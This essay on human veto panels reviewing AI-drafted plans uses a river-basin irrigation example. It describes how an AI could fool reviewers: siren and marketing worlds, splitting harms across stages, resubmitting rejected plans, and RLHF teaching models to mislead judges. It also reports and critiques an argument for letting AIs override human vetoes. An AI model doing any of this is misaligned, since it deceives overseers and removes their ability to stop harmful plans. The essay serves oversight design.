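Farquhar and colleagues give two limits on the size of a step, which also suit a stage. It should be small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Reviewers still need the running total in step 6. Suppose the organisers allow 50,000 extra tonnes of salt a year, which would put 2 million tonnes in the ground over 40 years, a fifth of the amount that would ruin the wells. Each stage of 150 changes adds 20,000 tonnes a year and would pass if reviewers considered it alone, but the third stage brings the running total to 60,000 tonnes, which is over the limit.

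Somebody also has to check the split, because whoever decides where to cut a plan can divide a harm between two parts. The checkers should be a person or small group who did not write or split the plan and have no vote on it. They confirm that every change appears in some part and that each part still mentions the changes it relies on. They also compare the sum of the parts with the result for the whole. If the parts add up to 250,000 tonnes of salt and the model of the full plan gives 400,000, the missing 150,000 come from an omission or an interaction between parts, and the reviewers wait until the checkers have found the cause.

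The organisers can test the reviewers by planting harms in practice plans that are visible only when separate parts are read together. For example, they might put a leaky canal in one part and new wells in another, and record whether anyone connects them. If reviewers catch harms within a part but miss those between parts, the organisers should have the plan split differently before they consider replacing the reviewers.

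## Keeping plans from being selected for their appeal

A panel's hit rate describes how it handles plans that nobody selected for their appeal to the panel. Suppose reviewers stop 99 of every 100 harmful plans in a test, and an AI then drafts 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful. About ten harmful drafts would get past the reviewers. If the AI submits a draft at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one of those ten. If it submits the draft that reviewers will like best, the result depends on whether one of the ten is more appealing than all 9,000 good drafts, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

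Searching many plans for ones that reviewers like favours plans that merely look good, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. This effect is called *selection pressure*. More testing does not solve the problem. A panel that catches all 300 bad plans planted to test it may still misjudge one plan in 10,000, and a search through 10,000 plans can find that one.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

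In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a malicious AI confined to designing future worlds, showing them to people, and faithfully bringing about whichever one they approve. It can do harm only through its choice of what to show. But a future is far more complicated than any method people have of inspecting it, so the AI can design one that passes inspection but is terrible in the parts nobody checks. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world.

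Armstrong uses the malicious AI only to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, an unlimited search through possible futures will eventually reach them, whoever runs it. The search will also find what he calls marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden harm but score as high as possible on whatever the inspectors look for. He thinks a truly good world is unlikely to score highest, because its inhabitants have other priorities than proving to an observer that they are happy. An AI that controlled a population of lifelike puppets could make them look happier than those inhabitants on any scale.

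A river plan could become a marketing world through ordinary budgeting, without anyone hiding anything. Suppose the budget covers either drains that carry salt away or more irrigation, but not both. The drains add nothing to the harvests shown in the summary, so the draft without them looks more appealing. Another stage of review helps only if it measures something the earlier stages missed, such as salt. Otherwise the search favours plans that score well at every stage.

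One reader of Armstrong's essay rightly objected that the most appealing world, even if it isn't the best, need not be worse than average. If appeal and value were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the most appealing would be about as good as one picked at random. Whether selecting for appeal gives a worse result than a random pick depends on what kind of mistakes reviewers make.

### How much of the winner's appeal is error

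Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a simple version in which the measure equals the true goal plus an error. Here the measure is a plan's appeal and the goal is its true value, both counted from the average plan:

appeal = true value + error

If true value and error both follow bell curves, the expected share of a very appealing plan's advantage that is real approaches

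(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if reviewers tend to overrate good plans and negative if they tend to overrate bad ones. If the two variances are equal and the error is unrelated to value, the share is a ÷ 2a, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

The next table applies this to the most appealing of several independent drafts, in standard deviations of true value.

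| Drafts searched | How much better than average the winner looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The organisers would be disappointed every time but would still gain from a longer search. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

Choosing the most appealing plan is riskier when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Take a plan that looks 10 standard deviations better than average. If value and error both follow bell curves, a value and an error that are each above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as an error above 10 alone. If value still follows a bell curve but the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³, almost all of the plan's appeal is error. This is because an error above 10 then has a chance of 1 in 1,000,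 while a value and an error both above 5 have a chance of about 1 in 440 million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error in a score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the options that meet the required score falls back to the average as that score rises without limit. If the tails are light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising. They also examined two automatic scoring models used to train chatbots, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but people's errors in judging a 40-year plan could be distributed quite differently.

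Independent errors can make the chosen plan fall back to the average but not make it worse than a random one, which partly supports Armstrong's critic. Even so, 3,000 changes picked at random in a river basin would probably do a great deal of damage.

Selecting plans by appeal does worse than average only if reviewers tend to overrate bad plans. Suppose the error's variance is four times that of true value, and the covariance between them is −1.5 times the variance of true value. The formula then gives (1 − 1.5) ÷ (1 + 4 − 3), or −0.25, so expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of appeal. Leaving out the drains creates this kind of link because the same decision raises the harvests and ruins the water. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case, in which pushing the measure too far does unlimited harm even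 though the errors average zero.

### Searching less

Armstrong proposes searching fewer worlds, because a small random sample may contain an acceptable world but is unlikely to contain a siren or marketing world. A reader suggested checking worlds in random order and taking the first acceptable one, and Armstrong agreed that this was better.

Suppose one draft in 100 is good, one in 10,000 is misleading (harmful but more appealing than any good draft), and reviewers would reject the rest.

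| Method | Good plan chosen | Misleading plan chosen | No plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appealing of 100 drafts | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| Most appealing of 460 drafts | 95% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Most appealing of 10,000 drafts | 37% | 63% | Almost never |
| First draft that passes | 99% | 1% | Never, if the search continues |

For these proportions, the best number of drafts is about 460. More drafts beyond that hardly improve the chance of finding a good plan, but they keep raising the chance that a misleading one appears and is chosen.

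Commenters objected that Armstrong had assumed how rare each kind of world is. He expected siren and marketing worlds to be much rarer than acceptable ones because they have to meet very specific criteria, but he had no way to count them. If misleading drafts were as common as good ones, the first draft to pass would be misleading half the time. Searching less only gives a rare misleading draft fewer chances to beat the good ones, without changing the proportion of drafts that are misleading.

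The assumption is especially doubtful when an AI writes the drafts, because its drafts are not a random sample. An AI that aims for approval could produce a misleading plan on its first attempt. Armstrong's remedy therefore needs an AI that drafts plans for some other purpose, such as preventing floods, without predicting what reviewers will think.

He also suggested building the choice from a few decisions that people consider important. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 34 million possible futures. He thought a set that small was unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the options is itself an AI that seeks approval. If each of the river plan's 3,000 changes is a yes-or-no decision, the number of possible plans has 904 digits.

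Taking the first acceptable plan also works badly if the standard is extremely high. Kwa and colleagues note that their result could apply to an agent that picks at random among options above a threshold. If it does, and errors are heavy-tailed, a very demanding threshold leaves plans no better than average. This complicates the advice to veto at slight unease when a disaster would be much worse than a lost opportunity. That advice suits an AI that submits one plan and accepts the answer, but if the AI can keep drafting until a plan causes no unease, stricter reviewers only make it search longer.

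### Resubmitting a rejected plan

An AI can also search by revising a rejected plan and submitting it again. If reviewers reject a harmful plan 59.6 per cent of the time (the hit rate in Yan's experiment), each review is independent, and the revisions leave the harm in place, the plan has a 92.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.596⁵) of passing within five attempts.

Resubmission also lets through good plans that reviewers stopped by mistake. The table is based on Yan's false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent and an assumed rate of one harmful plan in 100.

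| Attempts allowed | Harmful plans that pass | Good plans that pass | Good plans gained per harmful plan let through by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 94.1% | 230 |
| 2 | 64.5% | 99.7% | 23 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 99.98% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 92.5% | Nearly 100% | 0.02 |

In the cost model, a second attempt is worth allowing only if a missed disaster is less than 23 times as bad as a false alarm, and a third only if a missed disaster is less than 2.3 times as bad. An organiser who thinks a missed disaster is 100 times as bad should allow only one attempt.

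Real reviews are not independent, so resubmission achieves much less than the table shows if the same reviewers recognise the same harm every time, and more if the AI learns from each rejection what to change. A revision may also remove the harm, which is the best reason to allow one, but this can be hard to confirm because reviewers may reject a plan on intuition without stating an objection to check the new version against.

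Independent ethics boards, which review medical trials on people in the United States, have disagreed about the same proposal. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes an undercover test in which government investigators sent three boards a plan to try a fictitious surgical device on women. One board's members thought it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. An employee of the second called it "junk". The third voted unanimously to reject it, and one member called it the riskiest thing they had seen on that board. The approving board had not checked a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device. The other two asked for details that the investigators could not supply.

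Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the investigators had picked boards with light paperwork. But the test shows that a single approval can mean little if nobody knows how many boards refused. *FDA Opts Not to Regulate IRB Shopping* (FDAnews) describes the practice of choosing the boards that seem most likely to approve a trial. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the FDA considered making researchers tell each board about earlier reviews, but it withdrew the idea in a 2006 notice of the same name. Such a rule would not have stopped applicants who were already forging documents. The organisers should therefore keep their own record of submissions rather than rely on whoever submits the plan.

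### What training on approval does

Training can make an AI itself select for appeal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Across three set-ups, training raised approval by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. In the two set-ups with stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in the other.

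These figures are now doubtful as a measure of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the scoring model never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only short extracts, and more than 85 per cent of these lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they fixed this in one set-up and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests with people, and accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

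In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend withholding the stories from the scoring model by arguing that real people often have no time to check a long text. This argument is not very convincing as a description of normal chatbot training, but it fits the review of a superhuman plan fairly well, since reviewers who cannot check whether salt will reach the wells are in much the same position as a judge who has not read the story. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on approval does the most damage when the judge lacks the facts, and can teach the right answer when the judge has them.

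Selecting among a model's replies, without training it further, can have a similar effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI systems discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In one experiment, a scoring program picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With two open models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The program was not selecting for false claims, which seem to have been a by-product of replies that contained more information, since telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

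The gain in persuasion was smaller with commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, which gave the program less to choose from. The effect on accuracy was also small, but the program chose among only 12 replies, and a longer search might have a larger effect.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the changes were small. For one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, and real people preferred the trained model's pitches 56.2 per cent of the time. In the two exceptions, false claims in that model's social media posts became less common. Training for appeal does not always make a model less honest,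 and much of what it learns may be harmless salesmanship.

### Limits and what they cost

The most important precaution is to keep reviewers' verdicts out of the AI's training. The organisers also have to keep them out of any notes the AI can consult, and should not choose between versions of the AI by how often their plans win approval, since that also selects for appeal. The drawback is that the AI learns nothing from the reviewers' objections and may keep proposing things they find intolerable. If the AI is trained with a method such as MONA, which rewards it for an overseer's approval, the overseers must never sit on the panel. Even then, an AI that knows a lot about people in general can guess much of what a panel will like.

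If the organisers have to train on verdicts, they can label each one with how thoroughly the reviewer checked. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model wrongly agreed about 48 per cent of the time both before and after training on a flawed approval signal. The rate fell to about 22 per cent when the researchers added correct labels for the evaluator's strictness to the training data and then asked for answers suited to a strict evaluator. But three of the nine training runs failed to improve. The organisers could also use hindsight simulation, though this would select for plans that benefit from the simulator's errors instead of the reviewers'.

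A limit on the search has to cover explanations as well as plans, because choosing among 12 versions of a reply was enough to make it more persuasive. The AI can draft many plans and rank them by the floods, harvests and salt levels that the basin model predicts, but it should write only one explanation of the winner and should not rank anything by its predicted appeal. Ranking by the model favors plans that the model overrates, so the number of drafts still needs a cap, which means giving up some better plans. If the model's errors vary as much as true value does, the top-ranked of 10 drafts beats the average by only about half as much as the top-ranked of 1,000 would. A single explanation will also sometimes be poor, and reviewers will then reject good plans that they would have approved with a clearer one.

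The organisers can allow each plan one attempt and treat a revised plan as new only if its effects in the basin model differ substantially, so that a plan doesn't get another hearing just for being reworded. At Yan's rates, out of 10,000 plans, refusing a second attempt would lose about 550 good ones that a second attempt would have saved. When a revised plan returns, reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the record of earlier vetoes. Otherwise they may repeat those vetoes even if the plan has improved.

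Finally, the organisers can keep some reviewers in reserve, so that neither the AI nor the people who prepare its plans learn what those reviewers like. The reserve can judge a sample of approved plans without knowing that the main panel approved them. If the reserve's false-alarm rate is 5.9 per cent, it should object to about three of 50 good plans. Ten objections would be a strong sign that the plans had been fitted to the main panel's tastes. The reserve should also be able to veto an irreversible plan before it starts.

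Keeping a reserve means training and paying experts who seldom decide anything, and their veto would stop another 5.9 per cent of the good plans that reach them. The reserve protects the basin only if its members' blind spots differ from the main panel's. It also becomes less effective over time, because the AI or its developers learn something about what these reviewers accept whenever a verdict becomes known. The organisers can then move them to the main panel, but have to find new people for the reserve.

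## Deciding what happens after a veto

People may veto a plan because it is harmful or only because it is strange. When harmful plans are rare, most vetoes block good plans, so organisers need a way to release some of these without also releasing harmful ones. They should choose the procedure before the first veto, because afterwards anyone who wants the vetoed plan will favour whichever procedure is most likely to revive it.

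### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a veto over the whole future. He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Before the AI acts, its programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome. The judge can answer only yes or no, and so cannot redesign the future to suit their own preferences.

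Yudkowsky then asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, because moral progress means giving up some of today's beliefs.

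He does not conclude that nobody should look. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later treatment of the same proposal, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such an AI. If they look, they may reject a good future because it lacks glorious deaths in combat. If they refuse to look on principle, a fault in the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

Repeated vetoes can also let people steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would forbid the programmers to adjust the outcome but let them reject it and try again, perhaps three times. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4. According to Arbital, the danger is that after a dozen attempts, the one that passes will probably be the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

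Arbital also suggests a fallback for when the first outcome fails, and says the judges should vote without considering whether the fallback might be better. The same precaution suits a panel, because reviewers who expect a vetoed plan to come back improved may stop an acceptable plan in the hope of a better one. Organisers should therefore ask reviewers whether the plan is unacceptable in itself.

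### A veto for a wiser version of the reviewer

One answer to the objection about 1800 is to give the veto to the person the judge would become after learning and reflecting. Organisers could try something similar by having an AI predict what their panel would think after ten years of study. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that such a veto may fail to protect even the person it represents.

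In the paper's main example, designers want to give the veto to an idealised version of a man called Steve. They make a subtle mistake about what a human mind is, so their procedure produces a mind based on Steve's neurons that is not really Steve. This new mind understands the mistake and knows that it did not come from a human. It feels it has no right to overrule humans, and approves a plan that will hurt Steve. Steve doesn't object, because he does not understand the problem. The AI has no reason to object either, because its goal is whatever the designers' definitions imply.

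Requiring the idealised mind to approve of the procedure that produced it, an obvious safeguard, favours minds that would approve of any procedure that produced them and screens out minds that have noticed a flaw in theirs. If the AI's goal rests on the same flawed assumption, the safeguard removes the minds most likely to use the veto.

The same difficulty arises in less far-fetched cases. If an AI predicts that the reviewers would approve the river plan after ten years of reflection, nobody can check the prediction without waiting ten years. Organisers can still draw arguments from the prediction and show them to the reviewers, who then judge the arguments for themselves.

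### Whether disgust is evidence

The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known defence of unexplained moral reactions in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), an essay against human cloning first published in 1997. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But in crucial cases, he thinks repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people could completely justify their horror at cannibalism or father-daughter incest, and he does not think this makes the horror suspect. He treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence of a wrong, and puts the burden of argument on those who call it timidity or superstition.

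Kass also gives reasons that do not depend on disgust. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, so anyone who tried to clone a human would be running a dangerous experiment on a child who could not consent.

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers that most of Kass's examples, such as rape and murder, plainly harm someone, so nobody needs disgust to condemn them. She adds that people have also felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people in public places. It would be monstrous to call that disgust wise, she argues, so Kass needs a test to separate good disgust from bad, and he does not offer one. Some real wrongs, such as greed and sharp business practices, also fail to provoke disgust and can even win admiration.

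Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which Nussbaum describes, help explain both kinds of error. When people sniffed two vials of the same substance, they usually liked the smell if they thought it was cheese and found it repellent if they thought it was faeces. People also refuse to eat cockroaches that they know are sterile. Disgust responds to the idea of contamination, which often has little to do with danger. Suppose the river plan supplied a town with purified sewage. Reviewers might feel sick at the thought even though the water was clean. Salty well water looks clear and would disgust nobody.

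Econlib (2009), an economics website, calls repugnance "habitually unreliable" and lists things that once disgusted people, including vaccination, dissection and caesarean sections. The writer still feels faint at the sight of a syringe but has the injection anyway. The list is a good warning, but it includes only cases where repugnance was wrong. To judge how reliable repugnance is, we would also need to know how often it was right.

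Opinion polls show that people's first reactions can change greatly over decades. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and White people in 1958, 36 per cent in 1978, 64 per cent in 1997 and 94 per cent in 2021.

Opinion on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, moved faster. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought such methods were against God's will. In 1978, soon after the birth of the first IVF baby, 60 per cent approved, and 82 per cent considered IVF morally acceptable in 2024.

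People can get used to something bad, so a change of opinion does not prove that the first reaction was mistaken. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov to make this point, and lists IVF among the practices that people have simply got used to. But IVF also produced evidence, because doctors began with a few births and anyone who feared for the children could see how they developed. Organisers should give more weight to a change of mind that follows such evidence than to one that follows repetition alone.

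Clark and Fessler (2014) argue in *The role of disgust in norms* that disgust reveals what a person values, but not whether the thing that provoked it is wrong. They report the psychologist Paul Bloom's view that judgments based on disgust are no better than a coin toss, but point out that people also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism. After a veto based on disgust, organisers can therefore try to find out which value the reviewer thinks is under threat. For example, they can check the plan for deception if the value is honesty, or test the water if the reviewer is only worried about the purity of recycled water.

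### Reviewers who cannot say why

People condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story without being able to say why. This moral dumbfounding suggests that many vetoes will come without reasons. In the 2000 study that provides the evidence, by Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, an interviewer challenged every reason that students gave for their verdicts.

In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned whether such people really lack reasons. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurance that the siblings would come to no harm. Others held that incest is wrong whatever its results. Once the researchers set aside everyone with either kind of reason, hardly anyone was left who held a firm verdict without grounds for it. Agreeing with a reason does not prove that it caused the verdict, since people may adopt it afterwards. But the study suggests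 that the earlier interviewers had dismissed some good reasons.

Organisers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer says that the irrigation might ruin the wells, and an official replies that the plan forecasts safe water for 40 years. The reviewer has no answer, so the official records the veto as unexplained. But the forecast is part of what the reviewer doubts, so citing it does not refute the objection. Whoever asks for reasons should record and investigate each one, and should rule it out only on independent evidence.

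Reviewers can also invent reasons, as the hypnotised readers did when they called an innocent student a snob. So organisers should treat reasons as suggestions about where to look for a problem in the plan. Neither an articulate explanation nor a false first reason shows whether the veto was correct.

### The reversal test

Some vetoes come from a preference for whatever exists already. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). For a reviewer who vetoes the river plan because it raises the price of water by 30 per cent, it would work as follows:

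1. Identify the quantity that the plan changes, in this case the price of water.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction, a 30 per cent cut, would also be bad.
3. If the reviewer would welcome a cut, the test finds no sign of bias towards the present price.
4. If the reviewer thinks both changes would be bad, ask why the present price happens to be about right.
5. If the reviewer has no good answer, suspect *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs.

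Bostrom and Ord accept that step 4 can have good answers. Any change may be costly or risky in itself, and farmers may have bought their land relying on present prices. The test only requires the reviewer to find such an answer.

An objection to salt passes easily. The plan would raise the salt entering the soil from 600,000 tonnes a year to 1 million. A reviewer who dislikes this would welcome a fall to 200,000, so the objection is to the salt rather than to the plan's novelty.

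A second version, the *double reversal test*, helps when a reviewer defends the present position. Suppose a reviewer objects to taming the river but would not want more floods either. Heavier rain is about to double the number of floods, and the reviewer would build new dams to keep it at the present level. Years later the rain returns to normal, so with the dams in place there will be almost no floods. Would the reviewer remove the dams, if this could be done for free, to bring the old floods back? A reviewer who would keep them apparently prefers a river with fewer floods, and needs another reason to oppose the plan. That reason might be that floods leave fertile silt on the fields, a claim the organisers can investigate.

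Kass faced a similar challenge when a friend asked him to suppose that people naturally reproduced without sex and that somebody had just invented sexual reproduction. The friend asked whether Kass would defend the old way because it was natural. Kass replied that human life could not have existed without sex, because sexual desire is what first turns animals outward towards others. He at least tried to explain why the present arrangement is special, and people can debate an explanation in a way they can't debate a feeling of revulsion.

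The test works better for questions of quantity than for questions about whether an act is wrong. A reviewer who simply opposes coercion may object both to forcing farmers to sell their land and to forcing them to buy more, which looks like an attachment to the present distribution of land. The test also cannot show that a plan is harmless, because a plan can be harmful even if the reviewer who vetoed it has a strong bias towards the status quo. A failed test is therefore a reason to re-examine the veto, not to cancel it.

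### Whether AI should revise people's moral views

If an AI reasons better about morality than its reviewers do, some vetoes will block moral progress. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published in June by the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral arguments and change their values in response. It reasons that nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs that seemed normal at the time, so ours probably does too. It compares giving people a veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

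The essay's best argument against a veto is that it could produce false alarms on the plans that matter most. People readily accept moral changes they like, so the errors that remain are the ones they least want to correct. Suppose an AI proposed giving up a tenth of the basin's harvest to relieve the suffering of wild animals. Reviewers would probably refuse, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks they might be badly wrong. If they are, adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help.

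The chess comparison leaves out that we know Carlsen is better because he wins games, and nobody disputes the results. Nothing similar settles whether an AI is right about wild animals. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether the AI surpasses the best human philosophers and giving it philosophical tests. But philosophers disagree about the answers, and the wording of a case influences their verdicts about as much as it influences other people's. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics is hard to verify and leaves most of this problem for a sequel.

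Its conditions also allow for a human veto until people hand over decisions to AIs. People should do so only when they have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, have stable preferences, will not fix their current values for ever, and have done well with smaller decisions. Until then, people decide in consultation with AI. The essay also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system, and so of a river basin, while AIs decide what happens in distant space.

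People may also have a claim to decide whether or not they decide well. Yudkowsky argues that when helping a friend, you should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, their decision should stand. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand power to representatives, and that a system of government may matter for the quality of its decisions. But voters can remove a representative who goes wrong, and a veto gives the basin's inhabitants a little of that power over an AI.

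An AI can still help reviewers change their minds. This is safest when the AI has nothing to gain. For example, it could make a general case about wild animals in a year when no plan depends on the answer, and critics could reply. If it persuades the reviewers, they will judge later plans differently. An argument that comes with a vetoed plan deserves more suspicion, because the AI may have chosen that argument for its effect on the panel.

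### Five responses to a veto

Organisers can treat a veto as final, delay the plan, ask for reasons, run a smaller trial or appeal to a second panel. A step that releases a vetoed plan corrects a false alarm if the plan is good and adds a miss if it is harmful. In the cost model, such a step is worth having only if it releases more than L/C good plans for each harmful one, where L/C is how many times worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm.

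The table starts from 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in Yan's experiment, reviewers veto about 60 harmful plans and 584 good ones. The other assumptions are that reviewers can explain half of their correct vetoes and a quarter of their mistaken ones, that a trial reveals half of the harms and never makes a good plan look harmful, and that the two panels make independent mistakes.

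| Response | Harmful plans released | Good plans released | Worth having if L/C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final refusal | 0 | 0 | – |
| Delay alone | 0 while it lasts | 0 while it lasts | – |
| Release every plan whose veto has no stated reason | 30 | 438 | 15 |
| Release every plan that passes a trial | 30 | 584 | 19 |
| Appeal to an equally strict panel | 24 | 550 | 23 |
| Appeal to a much stricter panel | 1 | 200 | 200 |

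If a veto is final, a harmful plan that people have rejected can't be approved later, but neither can a good plan they rejected by mistake. A final veto suits a plan that could do irreversible damage and whose benefits people can get in another way.

A delay changes neither figure unless somebody learns something from it, as the engineers would by drilling test wells. Each delay therefore needs a question to answer, a deadline and a rule that the plan stays blocked if the deadline passes without an answer. Organisers should not just wait for reviewers to calm down and then vote again. Moral opinion can take decades to change, and a panel can get used to a harmful plan as well as to a good one. Approval of interracial marriage took more than 30 years to reach a majority, nearly as long as the river plan itself.

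Asking reviewers for reasons is useful as long as their veto stands even if they give none. If organisers override every unexplained veto, they discard warnings like the experienced nurse's and encourage reviewers to invent reasons, which will keep some good plans blocked.

A trial works well when people object to something unfamiliar whose effects appear quickly, such as a new crop. Passing the trial should clear only the part of the plan that was tested. If a missed disaster is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a passed trial justifies releasing the whole plan only if such trials would expose about nine in ten of the harmful plans that reach them. A trial of a few years would not be that reliable at detecting harm from salt that arrives in year 25.

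An appeal helps most when the second panel is stricter than the first. One veto has already raised the chance that the plan is harmful from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so slighter unease should be enough to stop it. In the bell-curve model with L/C at 100, the second panel's best threshold stops about 99 per cent of the harmful plans it sees and 65 per cent of the good ones. A panel only as strict as the first would release 350 more good plans, but also 23 more harmful ones, which count as much as 2,300 good ones. The second panel does not need to know about the veto. Its members can rate their unease from 0 to 10 as usual, and the organisers can apply a lower cut-off. The members should come from different backgrounds from those on the first panel, or they may find the same good plans strange.

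After a veto of the river plan, the organisers could proceed in this order:

1. Stop the whole plan, whether or not the reviewer can explain the veto.
2. Ask each reviewer privately which feature caused the unease, and record the answer without arguing.
3. Investigate factual worries, such as salt in the wells, with independent evidence.
4. Apply the reversal test to objections about quantities, such as prices, and ask reviewers with a moral objection what change would remove it.
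5. Try out separately any reversible part that nobody considers wrong in itself.
6. If the inquiries find no harm, send the plan to the stricter panel once. Treat a second veto as final unless the plan changes substantially.

The organisers also need a rule for what to do if the panel keeps vetoing plans. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes sensible people who switch off a veto because it has stopped one launch after another. They suspect that the veto is faulty and fear that a rival will launch something worse. But the fault could equally lie in the plans. Reviewers with Yan's false-alarm rate would have less than one chance in a million of vetoing five good plans in a row, so if the panel vetoes five in a row, either it has become stricter or the AI is proposing something bad.

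The organisers can find out whether the fault lies with the panel or the AI by mixing plans they already know to be good into the reviews. If the panel rejects many of these too, the organisers can retrain or replace it. If it approves them and rejects only the AI's plans, the organisers should keep the veto and look for the fault in the AI.
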